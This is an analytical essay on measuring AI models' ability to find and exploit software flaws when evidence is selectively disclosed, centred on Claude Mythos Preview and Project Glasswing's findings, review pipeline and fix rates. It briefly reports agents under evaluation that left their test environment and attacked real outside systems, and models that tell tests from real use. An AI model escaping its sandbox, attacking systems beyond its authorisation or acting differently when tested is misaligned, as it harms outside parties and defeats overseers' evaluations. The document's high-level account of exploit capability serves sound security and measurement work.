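# Estimating how well AI can hack real systems when the evidence is selectively disclosed

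## What is being estimated, and what the public can see

AI language models can search software for security flaws and write programs that exploit them. Estimating how well they do this against real systems is difficult because most of the evidence comes from AI developers, security firms, victims of attacks and governments, all of which choose what to report. The largest body of such evidence is from 2026 and concerns one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its developer, Anthropic, announced it in April and restricted it to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Those partners use it to secure software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

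By November, accounts of the programme's results differed widely. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings, which are possible flaws its models had reported and no one had yet checked. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post by a firm that sells vulnerability data, attributed about 0.5% of the year's entries in the main public register to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the individual numbers agreed. Anthropic had counted everything its models reported, while VulnCheck had counted only the flaws that made it through a long process of checking, reporting, fixing and cataloguing, and neither number measures how good the model is at hacking.

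### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner did not allow. Anthropic's models found one in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. A visitor who had not logged in could insert commands into the program's database queries and read anything in the database. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability. For Ghost, that would be a web request containing the inserted command. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or one that attackers use before a fix exists.

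The Ghost flaw has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record, a public entry that gives a disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish the records, so that different parties can be confident they are discussing the same flaw. The system is designed to name vulnerabilities, and counting its records is an imperfect way to count them. Anthropic lets the software's maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some have shipped a fix without one.

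Flaws also carry a severity rating, usually critical, high, medium or low, and sometimes a score out of ten. The report on the Ghost flaw put it at 9.1, which is critical. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the model, an outside security firm and the maintainer as possible assessors of each finding. Raters often disagree. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that in a large batch of findings rated "high" or "critical", 90.6% were real flaws, but reviewers confirmed only 62.4% at that level.

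The last term is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes details only after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, points out that this practice assumes discoveries are rare, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The practice also delays everything the public sees, so a flaw reported in September may leave no public trace until December.

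### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and breaking in

"AI can hack" may refer to any of three abilities, and headlines rarely specify which.

Finding a flaw means reporting a real weakness without a hint about where to look. Building an exploit means producing a working way to use a known flaw. Completing an attack on a defended organisation means getting in, moving between machines and reaching something of value before being stopped. Lbath and colleagues assess the first two but not the third, because it has no comparable check of correctness.

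The evidence on Mythos Preview is quite different for exploiting flaws and for finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI reached no such verdict on finding flaws. No benchmark of that skill had room left to measure improvement, and in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, the model found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Three days before Epoch AI published, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had called the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". This mostly doesn't contradict the seven-month lead, because Schneier was writing about finding flaws and Epoch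 AI's clear result concerns exploiting them.

Epoch AI also remarks that an attacker needs both abilities, which is true of zero-day attacks. But an attacker can also start from a flaw that someone else has found and fixed, and attack systems that have not yet installed the fix. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, starting from public patches, wrote exploits for browser engines within hours. An attacker with a stolen password may need neither ability. So we cannot infer from a large gain in finding flaws how many more attacks will succeed.

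Evidence on complete attacks is the thinnest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs models on simulated networks in which an agent must find and carry out a whole attack path. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. A simulated network still lacks much of what makes a real company hard to attack. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked several real outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lbath and colleagues count this as an independently confirmed case of agents choosing their own targets and completing attacks from end to end. The case shows that such attacks can happen, but estimating a success rate would also require data on the attempts that failed.

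### Capability, output and harm

Capability, as the word is used from here on, means expected success per unit of effort on a stated population of targets. If S is the number of successes when a model spends effort e on a target drawn at random from population T, then

capability = E[S | e, T] / e

"Success" has to mean one of the three abilities above. "Effort" may be money, computing or time, and should include the work of the people who prepare the targets and check the results. The population matters because the same model can look excellent on neglected code and mediocre on curl, whose maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Mythos arrived. The budget also has to be stated, because easy flaws tend to be found first and the last thousand dollars spent on a target will usually yield less than the first.

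Output is the total number of successes across everything tried, and it rises with spending. Suppose one model finds a real flaw for every $1,000 and its owner spends $1 million, while a second model finds one for every $500 and its owner spends $100,000. The first model finds 1,000 flaws and the second finds 200, so a ranking by output puts the weaker model first.

The Glasswing record is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with both Mythos Preview's release and Anthropic's commitment of up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Comparing how many flaws the old and new models find per dollar on the same code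 would separate the effect of the new model from that of the extra spending.

Harm is further removed still, since it depends on what attackers choose to do and how well defenders respond. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reported confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. In its November post, VulnCheck took a similarly low rate among Anthropic's finds as a sign that the evidence didn't support the talk of danger. This inference is weak. A programme that found only useless flaws would produce a low rate of exploitation, but so would a successful defensive programme, because attackers lose much of their chance to use a flaw when a defender reports it privately and the maintainer fixes it.

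Lbath and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a decade of public records. The time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened by late 2026. Defenders may have absorbed more findings at an unchanged pace, or attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways the catalogues capture.

### What selection does to an average

Suppose result i has value x_i, and someone publishes it with probability p_i. Over many results, the average of the published ones tends to

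Σ p_i x_i / Σ p_i

The true average is Σ x_i / N, where N counts all results, published or not. Write x̄ for that average and p̄ for the average probability of publication. The mean of the products p_i x_i equals p̄ x̄ plus the covariance of p and x, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Dividing by p̄ gives

published average = x̄ + Cov(p, x) / p̄

The error disappears only when p and x are uncorrelated. Survey statisticians have long used this expression for the error from people who don't answer questionnaires. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, take it from Bethlehem's 1988 work. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives an exact form for a data set that has already been collected, where each p_i is one if the item is included and zero if it isn't, and p̄ is the share included.

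In this invented example, a model makes 100 attempts to build an exploit against each of four programs. The table gives the chance that the public learns of each result under three patterns of disclosure. Each row can stand for a large number of similar programs.

| Program | Successes per 100 attempts | Showcase | Secrecy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
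| C | 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 30 (true) | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Under "showcase", a developer prefers to announce successes. The published average is (0.8 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 80 / 2 = 40, while the true average is 30. Under "secrecy", whoever holds the strongest results keeps them quiet, and the same calculation gives 20. In the last column, failures and the best successes both tend to stay hidden. The errors cancel and the average is correct, but the public has only a one-in-five chance of learning that the model can reach 60 on anything, which someone defending program A needs to know.

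Selective disclosure can bias a count and a success rate in opposite directions. The 400 attempts produced 120 successes, and under "showcase" the public can expect to hear of 80 of them. The public count is a third too low, while the apparent success rate is a third too high. A tally of CVE records can therefore understate how many vulnerabilities a model has found even when announcements from the same programme overstate how reliably it finds them.

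Halving every probability in the table would not change any of the three averages. How much gets published matters less than whether the published part resembles the rest. *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (National Research Council, 2013) makes the same point about survey response rates. Flygare and Hedlin had a rare chance to check this in two surveys, because they already knew the true answers, and they found less bias in the survey with the lower response rate. In a mail survey in the Swedish town of Solna, 41% responded, and their mean income was about 383,000 kronor, against 352,000 for the whole sample. In a survey of a university psychology department, only 28% responded, but their salaries were practically the same as those of the colleagues who did not respond.

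A large sample does not help either. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, while the one with 2,700 overestimated it by 14. Tens of thousands of findings from one vendor's programme have a similar problem, but Flygare and Hedlin could get the right answer from the tax agency, whereas nobody keeps a register of every attempt an AI model has made to hack something.

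### Which way the bias runs

Selective disclosure by developers pushes estimates upward, because a developer launching a model picks its most striking finds and rarely writes about runs that found nothing. Critics also select their evidence. Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck used the lower of two available counts of fixed flaws and ended its post by advertising its own products. This doesn't make VulnCheck's figures wrong, but it may explain the post's tone.

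Public evidence can also undercount attacks and discovered flaws. Attackers benefit from keeping a zero-day secret, and Lbath and colleagues cite an older measurement in which zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Cornelißen points out that when a Glasswing partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches flaws in its own software, those flaws never appear on Anthropic's dashboard.

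Embargoes hide further evidence. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, its public ledger shows only a date and a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint that later proves the secret report existed and was not altered. The project's name and the type of flaw appear once the disclosure window closes. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't yet had the capacity to report. All these findings should eventually become public. But if models keep improving, the results under embargo at any moment are the newest and probably the strongest, so the public record will keep lagging behind what the models can do.

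Weak testing can also make a model look less capable than it is. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes each x_i is correct, and a poor test gets x_i wrong. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons that put Mythos Preview level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an early version of the model, and others relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. Publishing all of those results would not have revealed the gap between the models. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

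## From a model's raw output to a published count

Anthropic runs a public dashboard that follows its open-source findings from the model's first report to a released fix. It covers only part of Project Glasswing, because partners handle flaws in their own software privately. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of flaws verified across the whole programme at 129,000 or more by October. The open-source part is the only one outsiders can follow step by step, and at each step someone chooses which findings go further. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic gave these counts:

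| Stage | Findings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Anthropic's models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Anthropic selects, six outside firms review |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | The outside firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

### What happens at each stage

The candidates include crashes as well as suspected vulnerabilities. The total combines results from Mythos Preview and several other Claude models, so it doesn't measure Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic chose which projects to scan, more than 1,000 of them by May. The dashboard doesn't show what the scans cost, how many found nothing, or how many flaws the models missed.

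The outside firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. By November the firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates, and that share was shrinking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), from 8 October, reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later there were almost 9,000 more candidates and only about 400 more reviews.

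The firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings valid, and Anthropic calls the resulting 94.2% its true positive rate. A finding counts as a true positive if the bug exists, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, the affected code is rarely reachable. Anthropic uses the firms' verdicts because maintainers can only give theirs after receiving a report. It describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact. The result depends heavily on who judges the findings. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers accepted 5 of 45 unreviewed findings as vulnerabilities and called 36 "just bugs".

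Anthropic sends reports by two routes, so the 5,087 reports are not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. Only 1,862 followed an outside review. The other 3,225, or 63%, went straight to maintainers and, according to the dashboard, may contain false positives. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings. Since October they have also been able to enrol in a free service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, that sends reports without human review. Yet the company's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, states that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". This is hard to reconcile with the dashboard unless Anthropic's own staff checked many of the reports that outside firms did not review.

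More than 4,000 of the valid findings had not led to a report that the dashboard counts. Anthropic blames its limited capacity for sending reports, but this may not be the whole explanation. Its public ledger lists the findings it has reported or plans to report, and a table of severity ratings for the ledger's firm-reviewed findings covers only 1,868 of them. So about 4,100 valid findings appear to have no ledger entry. Anthropic may not have entered them yet, or many may be bugs that other people had already reported and that Anthropic never intended to send. In the second case, known bugs would make up a large part of the 94.2%, and the published figures don't rule this out.

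"Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer has responded. "Patched" means that a fix appeared after Anthropic sent the report, even if the maintainer never replied or users haven't installed it. The patched count probably misses some fixes, because Anthropic has to search for the patch itself when a maintainer doesn't publish an advisory. It also excludes flaws fixed before the report arrived. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an earlier VulnCheck post on the programme, Garrity (2026) found 18 such cases among the entries Anthropic had revealed by September.

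The dashboard also counts 733 assigned identifiers, which is more than the number of patches. They consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and not all of them are public yet. One flaw can have both, and a maintainer can obtain either before a patch exists, so 733 is too high as a count of fixed flaws.

### The May projection

Six weeks into the programme, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) used the early reviews to estimate how many serious flaws Mythos Preview had found. The model had rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, at high or critical severity. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202:

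6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,873

The "nearly 3,900" flaws in the announcement include 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed and about 2,780 predicted from 4,450 findings that no one had yet checked. The prediction assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

The assumption would have been justified if Anthropic had drawn the 1,752 at random, and the total would then have had a margin of error of only about 120 either way. The announcement doesn't mention a random draw, and Anthropic usually puts severe findings first. Reviewers may therefore have started with the candidates that looked most serious or had the clearest evidence, in which case the rate would be lower among the rest and the projection is too high. For every ten percentage points the rate is lower among unchecked findings, the total falls by about 445 flaws. The projection could also be too low, for instance if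 the firms began with heavily audited projects where severe flaws are rare.

A comparison with November suggests how much selection can change such a rate. In May, reviewers agreed with the model's high or critical rating for 69% of the findings they judged real. In the November ledger, firms agreed for 1,373 of 1,430 findings, or 96%. Anthropic's models may have become better at judging severity, but the November table includes only findings that reached the ledger. Anthropic reports the most severe findings first, so those that the firms downgraded were less likely to be included. I would therefore expect the agreement rate to rise even if the models' judgement had not changed.

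Maintainers gave much lower severity ratings than the firms did. In September, Garrity compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### VulnCheck's figures beside Anthropic's

A week after the November update, VulnCheck wrote that the programme looked like "a staggering failure". By its account, Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings public, just 217 had fixes, and 1,654 were duplicates. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest. Its numbers come from Anthropic's pages, but the post misinterprets several of them.

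The ledger has 7,349 entries, most of which are still sealed. For a sealed entry, the public can see a date, a hash and sometimes severity ratings, but not the project or the type of flaw. Anthropic's label "disclosed" can mislead readers, because it means that Anthropic has told the maintainer about the flaw, and the public may still know nothing about it.

The ledger has 217 entries marked "fixed", while the dashboard counts 629 patches. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic normally waits some weeks after a patch before publishing details, to give users time to install the patch.

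This difference affects VulnCheck's trend even more than its total. VulnCheck's September post gave both counts, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 patches on the dashboard. The November post reports only the ledger's increase of 15, to 217, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the 217 as the result of the whole programme, although by May Mozilla alone had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

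VulnCheck also misread the duplicates. Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to well over 1,600 in November (the post gives both 1,654 and 1,670), as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. If a finding matches an issue that was already known, Anthropic marks the entry "withdrawn" instead. It also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new hash, so the 419 withdrawals aren't a count of mistakes.

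The duplicates do reveal a problem, and VulnCheck's calculation understates it. The 1,654 entries labeled as duplicates make up 23% of the ledger. VulnCheck gets 4.4% because it divides by all 37,966 candidates, although only ledger entries can receive the label. If the other candidates overlap to the same extent, the 37,966 would correspond to fewer than 30,000 separate flaws, even if every one were real.

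Many of the duplicates had also reached maintainers. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic counted almost 5,000 unreviewed reports in October. The November figure was 3,225 because, Anthropic explains, it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers may therefore have received well over a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic had already reported to them.

VulnCheck is right that discovery has outpaced every later step. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace up to then. From late May to early November, the number of candidates grew by about 15,000, while the number of reports, excluding duplicates, grew by about 3,500.

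VulnCheck also suspects that results from later stages don't change the true positive rate. Anthropic's definition largely supports this, because a finding that a firm accepts still counts as a true positive if the maintainer then declines to fix it. A second rate based on maintainers' verdicts would show how often this happens.

The records are also difficult to audit. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and doesn't publish the inputs behind its severity ratings. In September, Garrity found 70 CVE records in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another. Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without releasing the details. The ledger has since provided some of those details, but outsiders still can't recalculate the 94.2% without the firms' verdict on every finding they reviewed.

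### What a fix rate measures

Cornelißen recommends judging a scanner by the share of its findings that get fixed. That share is harder to inflate than a count of candidates, but it also depends on the people doing the fixing. Lbath and colleagues compared the share fixed across programmes that reach maintainers in different ways.

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot rely on fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. OSS-Fuzz tests open-source projects that have signed up for it, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel. Google has both Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, and Project Zero, a team of researchers. Patch the Planet is a programme of the security firm Trail of Bits.

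| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the project's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
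| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The survey's split between Anthropic's two routes differs from the dashboard's by nine reports, but the totals are the same.

Syzbot is the most useful comparison for Anthropic's reviewed reports. It reports crashes that a machine has observed, and its figures are from 2019 to 2023, before language models played any part in this work. Kernel developers still fixed only about a quarter of the reported bugs within 90 days, so Anthropic's 25% is not proof that its findings were poor.

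The share fixed is the product of two other shares:

share fixed = share worth fixing × share of those that maintainers have fixed so far

A fix rate of 25% could mean that 94% of reports are worth fixing and maintainers have fixed 27% of those, or that half are worth fixing and maintainers have fixed half of those. The fix rate alone can't distinguish a good scanner with overworked maintainers from a mediocre one with attentive maintainers.

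There is direct evidence that capacity was short. In May, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had described themselves as severely constrained and that some had asked it to slow down. Many reports are also too recent to judge fairly, since about two-thirds of the November total went out after 22 May. For comparison, Lbath and colleagues studied advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure programme. Among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

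Anthropic's May update gave a much shorter average patching time of two weeks for high- and critical-severity bugs, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it is too short, because it leaves out the bugs that were taking longer to patch.

Outside review probably explains some of the gap between 25% and 5% for Anthropic's two routes, since the firms remove false positives. The two groups also differ in severity. Firms rated about 76% of the reviewed findings in the November ledger high or critical. Mythos Preview itself gave such a rating to only 175 (16%) of the 1,129 reports that Anthropic had sent directly by May. A maintainer with little time would sensibly fix the severe ones first, even if every report in both groups were correct.

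High fix rates need the same care. Big Sleep's 94% comes from 87 reports, and a team that sends so few can choose its strongest findings and help each maintainer with them. Patch the Planet has a fix rate of 24%, but it has led to 506 fixes, compared with Big Sleep's 82. A programme can raise its rate by holding back doubtful or minor findings. This saves maintainers some work, but we learn little from it about what the programme's model can find.

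A fairer test of quality would compare AI and human reports sent to the same maintainers in the same period. Chrome's public bug tracker nearly allows this comparison. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 Chrome fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, and reports that credited an AI system with the finding in 16 to 26 days. These medians leave out reports that Chrome rejected or has yet to fix, so they can't show that the AI reports were more often right. They do suggest that valid AI findings don't wait longer for a fix than human ones at a well-staffed project.

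## What developers choose to announce

For the first six weeks, before the dashboard existed, the public evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability came mainly from what Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. On the launch page, Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, chose which of these to describe and gave the technical details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

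### The April launch

Their best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When some data goes missing on a network, the receiving computer can send back a list of the ranges that did arrive. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. An attacker could crash the machine by sending a start value so extreme that the comparisons overflowed.

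Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, another operating system. The FreeBSD flaw was the most serious of the three. A server copied up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96. Without human help, the model wrote an exploit that gave an attacker without a password full control of the server.

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. Outside contractors had checked 198 reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues argued in their post that if the remaining findings were similar, there would be over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

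Anthropic had sent the contractors the most severe findings first, so the 198 findings were not a random sample. They were probably also unusually clear cases, since agreement had dropped to 69% by May, even on the looser question of whether a flaw was of at least high severity.

Selective disclosure also made the launch examples look weaker in one respect. Anthropic could discuss few unpatched flaws, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the zero-day exploits they could describe were the simplest. Anthropic withheld the details of the browser exploits, one of which chained four vulnerabilities.

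### The best of many targets

Suppose a model scans 50 programs, and the number of flaws it finds in each follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 2. The programs are all equally easy, so any difference between them is luck. Let F(k) be the chance of finding k flaws or fewer in one program. The chance that none of the 50 yields more than k is F(k)^50, and the expected number of flaws in the best program is

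Σ (1 − F(k)^50) ≈ 5.8, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose a model finds an average of two flaws per program, and its developer tests it on 50 programs but announces only the best result. The model would look nearly three times as productive as it is. Over 1,000 programs, the expected best result for the same model rises to 7.9 flaws. A model half as good, averaging one flaw per program, would have an expected best of about 5.5 over 1,000 programs, almost the same as the better model's over 50. We therefore can't rank two models by their announced results unless we know how many programs each developer tried. Real programs also differ in how many flaws they contain, which widens the gap between the best result and the average.

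The same arithmetic applies to any striking feature, such as age. The oldest of several thousand bugs is likely to be very old even if most of them are recent.

For some purposes, the best result is still the right measure. An attacker who can choose among 50 programs may need only one serious flaw, but will usually have to pay for many scans that find nothing useful.

### Runs, costs and failures

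The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. They made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000 in total, roughly 400 times as much. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the cost of checking it.

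They are less complete elsewhere. For FreeBSD, they mention several hours of scanning hundreds of files, but not the cost or the number of attempts.

Another test shows how a success rate depends on which flaws are counted. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded on more than half of them, which is perhaps not much above 20% of the original list. The researchers then wrote up the two exploits they thought best showed its abilities. A reader who saw only those write-ups would not learn either success rate.

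Carlini and colleagues also report failures. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it never turned one into a working remote attack. It did build exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it.

The best evidence in the launch post comes from a comparison on fixed targets, which prevents anyone from inflating the results by picking the best targets afterwards. Anthropic ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused some 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds and one more serious crash. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took complete control of the program on ten targets. The post omits each model's cost per run, so we can't calculate successes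 per dollar.

Rankings can also omit the number of attempts. In June 2025 XBOW, a startup that sells automated security testing, reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. HackerOne ranks participants by reputation points, which they gain when companies accept their reports and lose when companies reject them as invalid. Those decisions provide an outside check on quality that a developer's own showcase lacks. But the points accumulate, so an automated system that tests many companies at once can overtake a more skilled person who works on a few. The ranking also leaves out the targets where no flaws were found and the cost of testing them.

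### Partners' accounts and sealed evidence

Epoch AI collected what Anthropic's partners wrote about Mythos Preview. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it had not found new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. XBOW also tested it and called it "a major advance", according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing.

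These firms know the subject, and Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox are hard to dismiss. But Anthropic chose who got access, and a partner with disappointing results has little reason to publish them. Palo Alto Networks' figure also combines results from several companies' models, so we can't isolate Mythos Preview's contribution from it.

For some of the sealed findings, Anthropic published hash commitments and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves only that a file existed, and that the file could be empty. Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented findings, since that would come to light within months. But the 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so findings in its backlog can stay sealed for longer. Even a released document can't show how many attempts failed.

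### Who gains from which account

When an AI developer announces a frightening result, the announcement can attract customers and investors and give the company more influence in debates about regulation. It can also be a sincere warning. A company might publish much the same announcement whether it feared its model or only wanted to market it, so the announcement is poor evidence of motive.

Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Details of an exploit can help attackers, and a reputation for danger can reduce sales. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that customers lost access to Mythos after a US government directive suspended its use by foreign nationals.

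Many of the critics have their own commercial interests. Fort founded AISLE, whose AI system finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and the same post advertises that system as a match for Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Schneier, who called the launch marketing, relied mainly on AISLE's research and is apparently an adviser to the company.

Critics can also choose tests that favor their case. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep sells a code scanner, and it tested only one type of flaw, which lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. It also discloses that it scored Mythos by a different method from the other models. The result isn't necessarily wrong, but it is weak evidence of how well Mythos finds other types of flaw.

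### Curl's experience

The curl project receives AI-generated vulnerability reports, so its experience provides a check on what AI developers announce. Its maintainers don't sell a scanner, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about both good and bad AI reports.

The early AI-assisted reports were bad. In May 2025, Stenberg complained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that curl had received no valid AI-assisted security reports so far. In July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In a talk that LWN covered, Stenberg estimated that about one in six submissions had been real in the past.

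Better tools arrived that autumn, and Slashdot's *AI Slop?* (2025) reported that AI tools had found 50 real bugs in curl. But worthless reports kept coming, and to discourage them curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

By April, the low-quality AI reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all of them involved AI, and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Most of this improvement came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so other models must have produced much of it.

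The Mythos scan followed in May. Stenberg never got direct access, but someone who had it ran the scan and sent curl the report. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, which was low severity. Three of the others were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug, which Epoch AI also counted as a false positive. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

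Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including a dozen or more with CVE records, though Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find. Many people replied that curl was simply very secure, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that experts disagreed about this. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) accepted that curl might be among the most scrutinised code in the world but said it still had security problems.

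Stenberg turned out to be right about that. Curl had published 188 CVE records when the Mythos report arrived, and its total of security fixes had reached 215 by early September. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced 22 more for October, including one for curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Unless most of these flaws were in new code, the Mythos scan missed dozens of vulnerabilities, so a shortage of flaws can't fully explain why it found only one.

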